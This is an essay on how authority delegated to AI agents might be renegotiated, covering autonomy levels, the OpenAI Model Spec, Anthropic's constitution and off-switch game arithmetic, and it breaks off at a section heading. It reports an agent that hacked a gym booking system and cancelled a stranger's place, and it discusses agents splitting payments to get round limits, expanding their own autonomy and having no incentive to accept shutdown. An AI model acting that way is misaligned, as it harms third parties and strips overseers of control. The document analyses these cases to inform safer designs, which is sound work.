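# Renegotiating delegation between people and autonomous agents: open problems in protocol design

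## What it means to renegotiate a delegation

When a person hands a task to an AI system that can act on its own, they also give it some authority, such as permission to spend money, send messages or change files. The amount of authority it should have may change as the work proceeds. Renegotiating a delegation means changing that amount after the work has begun, with one side proposing a change and the other responding. A protocol for renegotiation is a set of rules about who may propose a change, who decides, and how the change takes effect, is communicated and ends.

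Researchers took up the problem long before language models. The papers from AAAI's 1999 symposium *Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* deal with refineries, manufacturing cells, a space telescope and remotely driven vehicles, and include one titled "Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help". Most automated systems then had a fixed set of actions, whereas today's software agents take a loosely worded request, plan the steps and carry them out through a browser, an email account or a payment service. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan et al., 2026) lists the choice between acting, asking, waiting, interrupting, refusing and transferring control among the established problems of adjustable autonomy. It adds that in today's long workflows, the division of authority is often much less explicit than the result the user wants. Use of agents has also grown.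 *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville et al., 2026) cites an analysis by the AI company Anthropic in which users delegated a task to its coding agent in 27% of interactions in January 2025 and 39% that August.

### The basic terms

Suppose the owner of a small company lets an agent pay her suppliers for 14 days, with limits of 500 euros per invoice and 5,000 euros per week.

The owner is the *principal*, the person or organisation that grants an agent authority and on whose behalf it acts. The *agent* is an AI system or robot that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal that someone has given it. *Delegation* means handing over a task together with the authority to carry it out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) stresses the transfer of authority. It argues that dividing a job into parts and handing them out is not enough, because delegation also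 assigns responsibility and so makes someone accountable for the outcome.

The *scope* of a delegation is the set of actions, resources, spending and time that it covers. In this example, it covers certain payments within two spending limits over two weeks. The *autonomy level* is how much the agent may do within its scope before it must consult a person. The owner has set it high, since the agent may pay any invoice within the scope without consulting her. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which takes its notion of delegation from contract law, separates full delegation, where the agent acts for someone without constraints, from conditional delegation, where it may use its authority only while stated conditions hold. The owner has chosen conditional delegation.

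A *renegotiation* is a change to scope or autonomy level after work has begun, in which one party proposes the change and the other answers. An *expansion* gives the agent more authority and a *contraction* gives it less. An *approval* is a person's agreement to a single action or a change of scope. A *standing permission* is an approval that covers future actions of a given kind until it expires or someone withdraws it. *Revocation* withdraws authority already granted. A *transfer of control* passes a decision between an agent and a person, in either direction. A *handback* is a transfer in which the agent returns unfinished work to a person.

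### Ability, permission and autonomy

What an agent can do, what its principal permits it to do, and how much it does without asking are distinct but easy to confuse.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish what an agent is able to do from how much it does without human involvement. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. Another agent may have a browser, a code interpreter and a file system but still ask before each step. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, which does not simply rise with capability. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, rate what an agent is able to do on a separate scale, which they call agency. The scale runs from agents that only reason over supplied text, through agents with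 read-only access to outside sources, to agents that make payments and final submissions that are hard to undo.

Permission gets less attention in both works. Safin and Balta treat it mostly as a limit on which systems an agent can access, set by data-protection law and security policies. That is adequate when the technical limits match what the principal meant, but often they won't. If the owner's bank blocks any single payment above 500 euros, the agent could still settle a 740-euro invoice in two payments of 370. The bank would allow both, but the agent would have exceeded its scope, because the owner set her limit per invoice.

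Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) made separate judgments about how much of the work an AI should do, how closely they should stay involved, and who should have authority over consequential decisions. These are stated preferences, and what the same people would accept when busy may differ. Still, a protocol with a single setting for more or less AI could not express these separate preferences.

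The settings also affect one another. Safin and Balta argue that the more an agent does without people, the fewer chances anyone has to correct its errors, so its scope has to shrink to what it can handle reliably alone. If the owner widens the agent's scope, she might therefore sensibly lower its autonomy level. For example, she could let it deal with invoices of up to 1,000 euros but require it to ask about each one above 500.

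### Why the first grant is always incomplete

*An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) is one of several articles from August 2026 that retell a single report by ABC News in Australia, so they do not confirm each other. A man had asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to book his gym classes. According to The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*, the agent soon found a flaw in the booking software that let it reserve classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. The man then asked whether it could move him up the waiting list for a class later that week. The agent cancelled the place of the customer at the top of the list to test whether the software checked who was cancelling. It did not, and the man moved from fourth place to third. He told the agent to undo this, but it replied, "I have no way to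 restore them," according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*.

The man had asked for a result without specifying how the agent should achieve it. To forbid it from cancelling other people's bookings, he would have had to guess that the software allowed this. A general rule such as "do nothing that disadvantages anyone else" would have covered the case, but moving up a waiting list always disadvantages someone, so the agent would have had to work out which ways of doing so were fair. The man also had no right to cancel a stranger's place himself, so he could not delegate that authority. Asking him first would have been worthwhile because it would have given him the chance to refuse, which was the only proper answer.

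Mittal and colleagues call this transfer of discretion unavoidable, because people delegate in short, under-specified instructions ("fix a piece of code") and the agent has to fill in the rest. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to pick out 6,623 instances of agents handling a task in ways the user had not wanted. In 7.5% of these the agent did things outside the task, and in 4.2% it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. Needless requests for permission made up 1.2%. These figures are shares of complaints, and users are more likely to post about a deleted folder than a superfluous question, so they don't establish that agents ask too little far more often than too much. When the same researchers asked 73 experienced users about the failures, the ranking by Reddit reports had practically no correlation with how many of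 those users had encountered each one.

Careful wording would not solve the whole problem, because circumstances change after the grant. On day 3 of the owner's 14 days, a 740-euro invoice arrives that will incur a late fee if it isn't paid that evening. The weekly budget has room and the supplier is a regular one, but the owner is unreachable. When she chose a limit on payment size, she had not considered a larger bill with a deadline on a day when nobody could ask her.

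### The steps of a renegotiation

Any protocol that is to deal with the 740-euro invoice has to cover seven steps.

1. Trigger. Some event shows that the current grant no longer fits. Tomašev and colleagues list external triggers, such as a changed task, a cancellation, a jump in the cost of some resource or a security alert, and internal ones, such as slow progress, a failed check or an agent's finding that it needs a bigger budget. The invoice is an external trigger.

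2. Proposal. One side puts a definite change to the other. "May I pay this one invoice?" and "Please raise the limit to 800 euros" are different proposals, and the second would still be in force next week. The owner would also need to know the supplier, the deadline and the size of the fee.

3. Decision. Someone with the authority to answer says yes, no, or yes on conditions. The protocol has to say who that is, how long they have, and what silence means. On day 3 silence is all the agent will get.

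4. Taking effect. The new limit binds from some moment on, and some piece of software has to enforce it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of security mechanisms, describes credentials that carry their own limits and that an agent can narrow, but never widen, when it passes work to another agent. Contraction is therefore easy to build into the credential itself, while an expansion has to come from someone who holds the wider authority.

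5. Notice. Others may be relying on the old terms. If the owner's bookkeeper still believes in the 500-euro limit, a payment of 740 will look to him like fraud or a fault.

6. Expiry. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving agents verifiable identities, defines delegation as a permission over an interval of time, so that it lapses by itself at the end. A change made on day 3 needs an end date too, and it need not be day 14.

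7. Reversal. The same proposal allows for explicit revocation before the interval is over, for instance when an agent behaves maliciously. Revocation stops future payments and does nothing about past ones. Safin and Balta make the related point that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action and on what undoing it costs, whoever authorised it. The gym customer's place was lost just the same whether or not the user had agreed to the removal.

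Several recent proposals would make delegation open to change in this way. Tomašev and colleagues propose contracts with renegotiation clauses for unforeseen outside events. *Self++* (2026), a design framework for people working with AI in extended reality (virtual and augmented environments), calls for delegation that is "explicit, revocable, and renegotiable". In that framework, the agent proposes the plan, but the user has the right to override, pause or re-scope. Whether an agent should have any comparable right is disputed.

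### Five levels of autonomy, and the moves between them

The autonomy scale of Feng and colleagues has five levels, and each takes its name from the role left to the user. To show that the levels do not depend on ability, they describe one agent, with the same model, tools and request, at all five. For an agent that pays invoices the levels would look roughly like this:

| Level | The user is | How the work divides | Paying invoices |
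|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | The owner goes through the bills and has the agent fill in each payment form |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | The two share the pile, and the owner takes back a disputed bill |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and seeks the user's advice; the user steers by comment | The agent drafts the week's payments and asks which suppliers matter most |
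| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it meets a blocker or a consequential action | The agent pays, and stops for a sign-off on large sums |
| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything; the user has a log and an emergency off-switch | The agent pays every bill, and the owner reads about it afterwards |

A higher level of autonomy is not necessarily better. Feng and colleagues stress the trade-offs, and research in a Wharton School guide to AI agents, reported by The Indian Express, suggests that people more readily adopt agents with moderate decision-making autonomy than those with very little or a great deal.

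The owner's agent comes closest to level 4, which requires an approver. While the owner is out of reach, the agent could wait, drop to a lower level by handing the bill to the bookkeeper, or act as if it were at level 5 for one payment. The scale describes each of these positions well, but it doesn't specify who may start a move from one to another, what evidence justifies the move, how long it lasts, or who is told about it.

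Feng and colleagues address one kind of change by proposing certificates, issued by an outside body, that state the highest level at which an agent may run with given tools in a given environment. A new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must then apply for renewal. This suits a developer shipping an update, but it doesn't help an owner and an agent with an urgent task, such as an invoice due that evening. Safin and Balta come closer with two kinds of pause. The designer fixes a checkpoint in advance at a certain step, while the agent starts an escalation itself when it judges that it should not go on alone. Escalation works while the task is running, but it can only reduce the agent's autonomy, because it brings a person back in. If no one answers, the agent's situation is unchanged. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* identifies a similar gap in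 security, where delegation needs a scope that others can verify and rules for maintaining that scope as the workflow changes.

### Three views and four questions

What those rules should be depends on who has the authority to change the delegation. On one view, only the principal does. The agent may ask, but if the owner doesn't answer, it leaves the invoice unpaid and she bears the fee. A second view, which draws on Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone's theory of delegation, treats delegation as a two-way agreement. An agent that has taken on the job has commitments of its own, and it may propose new terms or hand the work back. On a third view, authority should shift by rule, as in the transfer-of-control strategies of adjustable-autonomy research. The owner might have answered in advance by setting a rule on day 1 that if she has not replied by six o'clock, the agent may pay a known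 supplier once, up to 800 euros.

The three views differ on four design questions: who may start a negotiation, whether a person's approval counts as agreement, how the parties record and communicate a change, and how they reverse it.

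## The view that the principal alone decides

On this view, the person who grants a delegation keeps authority over it. The agent may report that the terms no longer fit, ask for different ones, and refuse work it thinks is wrong. It may not change the terms itself or treat the person's silence as consent.

Under this view, an agent may refuse an action because refusing gives it no new power. If it declines to pay a suspicious bill, the owner can still pay it herself, but an agent that pays a bill against her terms has made a decision that was hers.

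The best argument for the view is that the owner set a limit so that she could stop watching the agent. If the agent may exceed the limit whenever it has a good reason, she can't know how much she could lose without predicting its reasons in cases she hasn't thought about. A limit that holds whatever the agent believes gives her a known worst case, here 10,000 euros over the two weeks. The rule about silence protects her in a similar way, because the agent usually chooses when to ask, and so does anyone trying to defraud her through it. If an unanswered request became permission after a few hours, either could get a dubious request approved by sending it just after she boarded a plane.

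### OpenAI's rules on the scope of autonomy

OpenAI has written much of this view into its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. So "the principal" is several parties with different levels of authority. If the owner rents her payment agent from a software firm, the firm may have set a cap that she can't lift.

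OpenAI calls for an agreed scope of autonomy when a model works by itself. The scope covers which sub-goals the model may pursue, what side effects it may cause, what resources it may use, how long it may run and when it must come back for approval. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a user who wants a business trip to London. Before booking, the model must propose a definite scope to the user, with a budget of at most 4,000 dollars and 24 hours to finish. It must then stay inside those limits even if an action outside them would serve the user's interests. The other two views would dispute that last requirement.

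OpenAI's chain of command, which ranks whose instructions prevail, supports the same rule. The previous October's version of the *Model Spec* (2025) put OpenAI's fixed rules first, followed by its system messages, developers' instructions, users' instructions and a set of soft guidelines. The model's own earlier messages, tool outputs and quoted text came last, with no authority. The blogger thezvi compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. Under it, an agent can't widen its scope by writing in its notes that the owner would surely agree, and a supplier can't widen it with a line on an invoice. In a similar example reported by Clubic, a model applying the security rules on a company's internal wiki finds an instruction there to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. The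 model has to pause and ask, since someone may have tampered with the page.

A model can leave decisions to the principal without following instructions rigidly. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI asks for good judgment in situations that instructions don't address, combined with faithfulness to human intent and oversight. These aims are in tension because a model that is good at guessing what people want is more likely to act on its guesses. In a passage that thezvi reproduces, OpenAI says that a model may help users think about what they would want on reflection, but must not treat its prediction of their decision as a decision they have made. For the same reason, silence can't count as consent, even if the agent is 95% sure that the owner would say yes.

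In another of Clubic's examples, a user tells the model to get a $150 ticket-change fee waived by any means. Customer service explains that the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family. Its remaining job is to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay.

Letting the principal alone decide doesn't settle which of her instructions applies when they conflict. If a user has told the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse and then asks for a chocolate cake, the model checks whether they want to make an exception and orders the cake if they confirm. Thezvi would like people to be able to bind themselves more firmly. The same problem could arise for the owner, who set her limits calmly on day 1 and might waive them from a departure lounge on day 3. Under the Spec's default, the agent would follow her later instruction,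 but check first if it wasn't clear that she meant to override the earlier one.

The October revision also lets users decide more about side effects. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that controlling and communicating side effects is now a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation. Thezvi, who regrets that the principle was moved from the highest level, points out that users can explicitly override user-level principles. This fits the view, since the principal can waive caution on her own behalf. But side effects often fall on other people, such as the customer who lost a place in the gym class, and a user can't waive caution on their behalf.

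A model may also fail to comply with the Model Spec. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, stresses that the document describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI concedes that its production models do not fully match it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that training can lag behind the text and can't cover every situation, and that a model may learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons and then behave differently somewhere new. An owner who needs the 500-euro limit to hold should therefore have her bank enforce it too.

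### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies less on rules and more on character and judgment, but it takes a similar position on oversight. It gives very high priority to not undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct AI systems during the current period of AI development. Claude may disagree openly and may refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, as a conscientious objector would. It may not lie to its principals, sabotage the work, or try to escape monitoring or shutdown. OpenAI's October revision adds a similar section. According to Cornelißen's summary, it says the model should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade supervision.

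Anthropic's case for deference starts from the fact that training is imprecise. A model could end up with mistaken values without knowing it, so people need to be able to notice and correct them. This case doesn't depend on the human being the better judge. The constitution allows that Claude might sometimes be right, and even justifiably confident, that overriding its overseers would be good. But it argues that people don't have Claude's evidence, and that Claude should be an AI they can trust on the evidence they do have.

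The constitution also treats the present limits as temporary. Anthropic expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in their values and behaviour grows. It considers giving them irrevocable, high-stakes power a much larger step, which it wants to avoid for now. People decide throughout when to extend autonomy, and a model can't conclude for itself that its record is good enough. Anthropic doesn't specify how much trust the next extension would require, so this is a statement of direction more than a procedure. A protocol for the owner's agent would have to be more definite, for instance about how many correctly paid invoices would justify a higher limit.

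Anthropic recognises that waiting for a person slows long tasks, and it asks Claude to look for ways round the delay, such as posing a question while continuing other work, or making choices that are easy to see and reverse. A pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. Anthropic also says that if another agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved the action, and that report might be wrong.

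### The off-switch game

Both companies instruct their models to defer. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell ask whether an agent could have its own reason to defer. They describe an agent that wants whatever the person wants but is unsure what that is.

Let U be the value to the person of an action the agent is considering, and let stopping be worth 0. The agent has only a probability distribution over U. Acting at once is worth E[U], the expected value of U, so the best the agent can do alone is max(E[U], 0). It can also defer, by proposing the action and leaving the person able to switch the agent off. A person who knows U will allow the action if U is positive and block it if U is negative, so deferring yields max(U, 0) in each case and E[max(U, 0)] on average.

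Deferring can't come out worse. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. The same holds for the averages, so E[max(U, 0)] is at least max(E[U], 0). The inequality is strict whenever the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

| The agent's choice | If U = +10 | If U = −20 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
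| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a person who blocks bad actions with probability q | +10 | −20(1 − q) | −2 + 8q |

Acting has a negative expected payoff, and stopping gives up a probable gain. Deferring to the principal keeps the gain and removes the loss, so the agent does best by leaving the switch alone, even without a special rule requiring it.

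The last row replaces the perfect judge with a person who approves every good action but catches a bad one only with probability q. The good actions contribute 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the bad ones that get approved subtract 0.4 × 20 × (1 − q) = 8(1 − q), so deferring to this person has an expected value of −2 + 8q. That beats stopping only if q exceeds 0.25. At q = 0.1 the value is −1.2, and the agent would do better to stop than to ask. Asking someone who will approve the request regardless is little better than acting without asking, although people commonly treat asking first as the safe choice. People tend to approve most of what agents put to them, but a high approval rate doesn't by itself determine q, which depends only on how they respond to bad requests.

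Wrongful refusals also reduce the value of deferring. If the person approves good actions only with probability r, deferring is worth 6r + 8q − 8. If she refuses a third of the good requests (r = 2/3), asking her is better than stopping only if she catches more than half of the bad ones (q > 1/2).

The agent's reason to defer also shrinks as it becomes more confident. If the probability of +10 rises to 0.95, acting at once is worth 8.5 and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 9.5, so the gain from deferring falls from 6 to 1. If the judge refuses one good action in five, deferring is worth at most 7.6, and the agent does better by acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors conclude more generally that such an agent must remain uncertain about what people want if it is to keep deferring, and that it needs more uncertainty when the person is more error-prone.

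An agent can also be confident and wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey built examples in which programmers had made a mistake in the set of goals that the agent considered possible. The agent then had no incentive to obey a shutdown command, because under its faulty model the command carried no useful information. This is a problem for anyone who hoped uncertainty alone would produce deference, since people most need to be able to shut an agent down when its model is faulty. It is also a fairly good reason for OpenAI and Anthropic to ask models outright to support oversight, without waiting for each one to work out that deferring is worthwhile. Today's language models don't explicitly calculate expected utility, so the game is better evidence about what a designer should aim for than about how a given agent will behave.

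### When the principal is absent

The game assumes that the person always answers. Suppose instead that she answers in time with probability a. If silence means no, the agent gets an average of −2 + 8q when she answers and 0 when she doesn't, so its expected payoff is a(−2 + 8q). If silence means yes, the agent acts without her input whenever she doesn't answer, and its expected payoff is −2 + 8aq. If she is careful (q = 0.9) but hard to reach (a = 0.2), the expected payoff is 1.04 when silence means no and −0.56 when it means yes.

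The gap between the two policies is 2(1 − a) for any q, which is the average loss from acting without her answer multiplied by how often she fails to answer. If acting without her answer produced an average gain, the same calculation would favour reading silence as a yes. So the game supports "silence means no" only for actions that lose on average without her answer. A defender of the view that the principal alone decides needs another argument to show that silence never means yes.

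The most promising reply is that the agent itself would have to judge whether acting without consulting its principal is a gain, and an agent that has misunderstood its principal will misjudge that too. Acting may also be riskier while she is away, because people who send fraudulent requests prefer those times. She can also avoid much of the harm of being away by deciding in advance. A standing permission that she grants on day 1 is still her decision, and the agent that uses it on day 3 is inferring nothing from her silence. But she can't write a permission for a case she hasn't imagined, so part of the objection stands.

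### When the principal knows less than the agent

Agents often know things about the work that their principals do not. Suppose the odds are the original ones, but the agent has found out whether U is +10 or −20, while the owner knows only the probabilities. The action's average value is −2, so she will sensibly refuse to approve it, and an agent that always defers to her gets 0. An agent that acts only when U is +10 gets 6 on average. Deferring is now the worse policy, even though both sides want the same outcome.

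*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Andrew Garber, Rohan Subramani, Russell and others, models an agent and a person who each observe only part of the situation. Even when the person is perfectly rational and shares the agent's goals, the best joint strategy sometimes has the agent avoid being switched off.

In the simple case above, if the agent tells her what it knows and she believes it, she approves the good actions, and deferring is worth 6 again. Garber and colleagues found that this doesn't work in general. More communication never lowered the value of the best joint strategy, but adding a channel that could carry only limited information sometimes made the agent defer less. An approval request on a phone screen is such a channel, so we can't assume that adding short explanations to requests will make agents more deferential.

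Another reply is to question how much the agent's knowledge is worth. Suppose the agent reads each case correctly with probability k. Acting on its reading yields 14k − 8, which is 3.2 at k = 0.8. An owner who approves all good requests does better than that if she catches more than 65% of the bad ones. By this arithmetic, the better judge should decide, and sometimes that will be the agent. But the owner can't observe k directly. She would have to rely on the agent's own report or build up a record over many cases, and an agent with subtly wrong aims could report high confidence whether or not its readings were accurate. Anthropic's argument about evidence therefore applies here too. It justifies keeping the decision with the owner until she has grounds to trust the agent's judgment, and it weakens as that record grows.

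Principals also know things that agents don't. OpenAI notes in its account of the Spec that a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation or what outside safeguards exist. The owner may be in dispute with the supplier, or may have already paid the bill from another account.

### The 740-euro invoice

Under this view, the agent asks the owner on day 3 to approve this invoice. It can try more than one way of reaching her and prepare the payment so that she only needs to reply once. Meanwhile, it keeps paying invoices within its scope. It may not split the bill into two payments of 370 euros; thezvi reports that the Model Spec has a new note against getting around restrictions by indirect action. It also may not accept approval from the bookkeeper unless the owner has given him authority to raise the limit. If no answer comes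 by the evening, the agent leaves the invoice unpaid.

The cost of holding back the payment is the late fee, which probably buys the owner very little protection in this case. Suppose the fee is 40 euros and she couldn't recover a payment made in error. Paying then saves her 40 euros if the invoice is genuine and loses her 740 if it isn't, so paying is the better bet as long as the chance of a bad invoice is below about 5%. For a regular supplier whose details haven't changed, that chance may well be lower. At 1%, holding back costs her about 32 euros on average. At 10%, which might be more accurate for a large bill that is suddenly due the same day, it saves her 38. The agent can't be sure which sort of invoice it has, and under this view the owner doesn't have to depend on its guess.

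The owner could have avoided the late fee by deciding earlier. In the Spec's closest example, as Clubic reports it, a user lets the model pay a vendor's recurring invoices below 5,000 dollars without asking. The model must still stop if the bank details differ from the previous month's, a common sign of a fraudster posing as the supplier. The owner could grant similar permission on day 4 for invoices of up to 800 euros from regular suppliers whose bank details haven't changed, but by then she will already have paid one late fee.

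## The view that delegation is a two-way agreement

An agent that takes on a job accepts terms a principal has offered. On this view, both sides therefore have some say when the terms no longer suit the job. The agent may propose new terms, expect an answer, and hand the work back if the two can't agree. Some versions go further and let the agent depart from the terms on its own when it has good reason to think the principal would approve.

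The main argument for this view is that people usually delegate because they lack the time, knowledge or skill to do the work themselves. The agent will therefore often be the first to notice that an instruction is useless, impossible or harmful to something else the principal cares about. If the agent can only obey or refuse, the principal loses some of the benefit of delegating.

### Levels of delegation and help

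In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, presented at the 1999 symposium, Falcone and Castelfranchi call the principal the client and the agent the contractor. In what they call weak delegation, the client merely relies on something that another party will do anyway. For example, an owner who knows that her bookkeeper checks the bank statement every Monday may skip the check herself without telling him. Strict delegation rests on an agreement, in which the contractor knows that the client is relying on it, accepts the task and commits itself to the client. Only strict delegation can be renegotiated, because weak delegation has no agreed terms to change.

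Clients also vary in how fully they specify a task. "Pay invoice 212 by bank transfer today" is close to what the theory calls closed delegation, where the agent only carries out a given action. "Keep the suppliers paid" is open delegation, where the agent has to work out how to achieve the result. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that some openness is unavoidable, because the client often lacks the up-to-date local information needed to specify every step, and even an agent with a closed instruction has to monitor and adapt what it does.

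An agent can also choose how closely to follow the client's literal request. The theory has five levels of help, shown here for an agent whose owner has told it to pay a 480-euro invoice by bank transfer.

| Level of help | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Exactly what the client asked | Transfers 480 euros |
| Overhelp | The task and something more, within the client's plan | Makes the transfer and sends the receipt to the bookkeeper |
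| Critical help | Gets the result by another route | Pays by card because a transfer would arrive late |
| Critical overhelp | Changes the route and does something more | Pays by card and sends the receipt to the bookkeeper |
| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest the client overlooked, and leaves the task at least partly undone | Holds the payment back because it would leave too little in the account for Friday's wages |

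At every level above the first, the agent departs from the instruction to help, which can lead to what Falcone and Castelfranchi call a collaborative conflict. Sometimes the cause is poor coordination. If the agent pays by card when the bookkeeper has already queued a transfer, the supplier gets the money twice. The two sides may also disagree about what an action will achieve, for example if the agent pays early to collect a discount that the owner knows the supplier has withdrawn. Or the owner may object to the agent making the decision at all. The agent may be right about Friday's wages, but the owner never let it decide which bills should wait.

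Falcone and Castelfranchi think most departures cause no trouble, because the client has entitled the contractor to make them. An agent has this entitlement when both sides know that the client is committed not to oppose the action or be surprised by it. The entitlement can be implicit, which conflicts with OpenAI's rule that an agent working alone must stay inside a stated scope. The owner has probably entitled her agent to send receipts to the bookkeeper, though she never mentioned it, but it's much less clear that she has entitled it to hold back a payment.

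The theory also leaves out contractors with goals of their own and harm to people who are not party to the delegation, both of which matter for today's agents. Falcone and Castelfranchi deliberately set aside such contractors, and the conflicts they consider arise only from the client's plans and authority. Harm to an outsider occurred when an agent went beyond its user's question to help him and cancelled a stranger's gym booking.

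### Adjustments by either side

Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent*, argue that either side can adjust a delegation, and in either direction. That gives four cases:

- The client expands the agent's autonomy. After a week of correct payments, the owner raises the limit from 500 to 800 euros.
- The client contracts it. The agent pays one invoice twice, and the owner tells it to ask about every bill from that supplier.
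- The agent contracts its own autonomy. A foreign invoice is within its scope but has a tax treatment it can't check, so it passes the decision to the owner.
- The agent expands its own autonomy. A regular supplier's bill comes to 505 euros because of a delivery charge, and the agent pays it and tells the owner.

If the principal alone decides, the agent could do everything in the first three cases but would have to ask in the fourth. Falcone and Castelfranchi attribute a client's adjustments to a crisis of trust, and a contractor's to disagreement with the trust placed in it. The agent that pays the 505 euros is more confident in its own judgment, or in the circumstances, than the owner was when she set the limit.

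They also count the agent's freedom to start or restart a negotiation as part of its autonomy, and call it meta-autonomy. The owner could therefore adjust that freedom too. She might let the agent bring up the payment limit with her once a week, but tell it never to ask for access to the payroll.

Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022), in *Human-robot interaction through adjustable social autonomy*, describe a robot that learns how far to trust its reading of a user. They designed a simulated experiment to show that the user stays satisfied even as that reading gets worse. The experiment is more relevant to choosing how to help than to choosing who has authority, since a user can be satisfied with a result without having agreed to how the robot reached it.

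### Agreeing at run time on who decides

Another group of researchers treated who decides as something agents could settle by agreement. *Goal and Responsibility Allocation in Sensible Agent-Based Systems* (McKay and Barber, 1998) separates owning a goal from planning how to reach it. A locally autonomous agent does both. A command-driven agent owns a goal but leaves the planning to a master agent, and the members of a consensus group share the planning for related goals. When an arrangement involves several agents, as most of these do, the agents need an "Autonomy Level Agreement" with one another.

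Barber, Martin and McKay (2001), in *A Communication Protocol Supporting Dynamic Autonomy Agreements in Multi-agent Systems*, provide a way for agents to form such agreements while the system is running. They specify it with conversation state machines. A state machine of this kind lists the states that a negotiation can be in and the messages that move it from one to the next. A simple one for the owner and her agent might work like this:

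1. The old arrangement is in force. The owner decides on bills above 500 euros, and the agent decides on the rest.
2. The agent proposes to decide on one supplier's bills of up to 800 euros until day 14. The old arrangement stays in force while the proposal is open.
3. The owner accepts, rejects or makes a counter-proposal, such as allowing this one bill only. The agent then has to answer the counter-proposal. If the deadline passes without an answer, the proposal lapses.
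4. After an acceptance, the agent confirms that it has received it, and the new arrangement takes effect. Without the confirmation, the owner might believe that the agent was paying the bill while the agent was still waiting for her.
5. Either side can end the new arrangement by giving notice, and the old one returns.

Such an agreement can cover a single goal, so the owner could keep the decision about one supplier and delegate the decision about another. But Barber and her colleagues designed their protocol for agreements among software agents, which can restrict themselves to a fixed set of messages. A person might instead answer "fine, but keep an eye on the cash", and the agent would have to work out whether that was an acceptance or a counter-proposal.

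The state machine also doesn't help with the 740-euro invoice on day 3, because the owner can't answer the proposal, and handing the bill back wouldn't get it paid. A two-way agreement needs both parties to be present, unless they agreed in advance what happens when one is absent.

### A vocabulary for changing terms

Research on commitments between software agents offers more exact words for what the parties do. Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, writes a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). The debtor owes it to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. The agent's main commitment could be C(agent, owner, a valid invoice of up to 500 euros arrives, the agent pays it on time). Singh's operations then describe different changes:

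| Operation | Effect | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Establishes the commitment | The agent accepts the job on day 1 |
| Cancel | The debtor withdraws | The agent tells the owner that it will no longer pay a certain supplier |
| Release | Frees the debtor from the commitment | The owner tells the agent to leave that supplier to her |
| Delegate | Puts another debtor in place of the first | The agent passes the payment to another agent |
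| Assign | Puts another creditor in place of the first | The owner sells the company, and the agent now owes its work to the buyer |

Cancelling and releasing both end a commitment, but only cancelling can violate it. In *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, a debtor violates a commitment by cancelling it after the antecedent holds, whereas cancelling earlier only terminates it. If the agent tells the owner on day 2 that it can't handle a supplier's bills, she has time to make other plans, but if it waits until the day a bill is due, it has let her down. This distinction is a reason for a protocol to treat early and late handbacks differently.

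In Singh's work, the original debtor remains ultimately responsible after delegating to another agent, so the owner's agent couldn't excuse a missed payment by blaming an agent it had hired.

Falcone and Castelfranchi define delegation through what the parties believe and intend. In *An Ontology for Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, whether a commitment holds depends on facts in the world, unless the commitment is about someone's state of mind. This second approach is easier to use with language models because the owner can check whether her agent paid the bill, but can't readily check what it intends.

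Commitments describe duties, however, and renegotiating a delegation also changes permissions. If the owner releases the agent from its duty to pay a supplier but forgets to remove its access to the bank account, the agent can still spend her money. A protocol therefore needs operations for permissions that match those for commitments, and releasing an agent from a duty should normally revoke the related permissions.

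### The argument from teamwork

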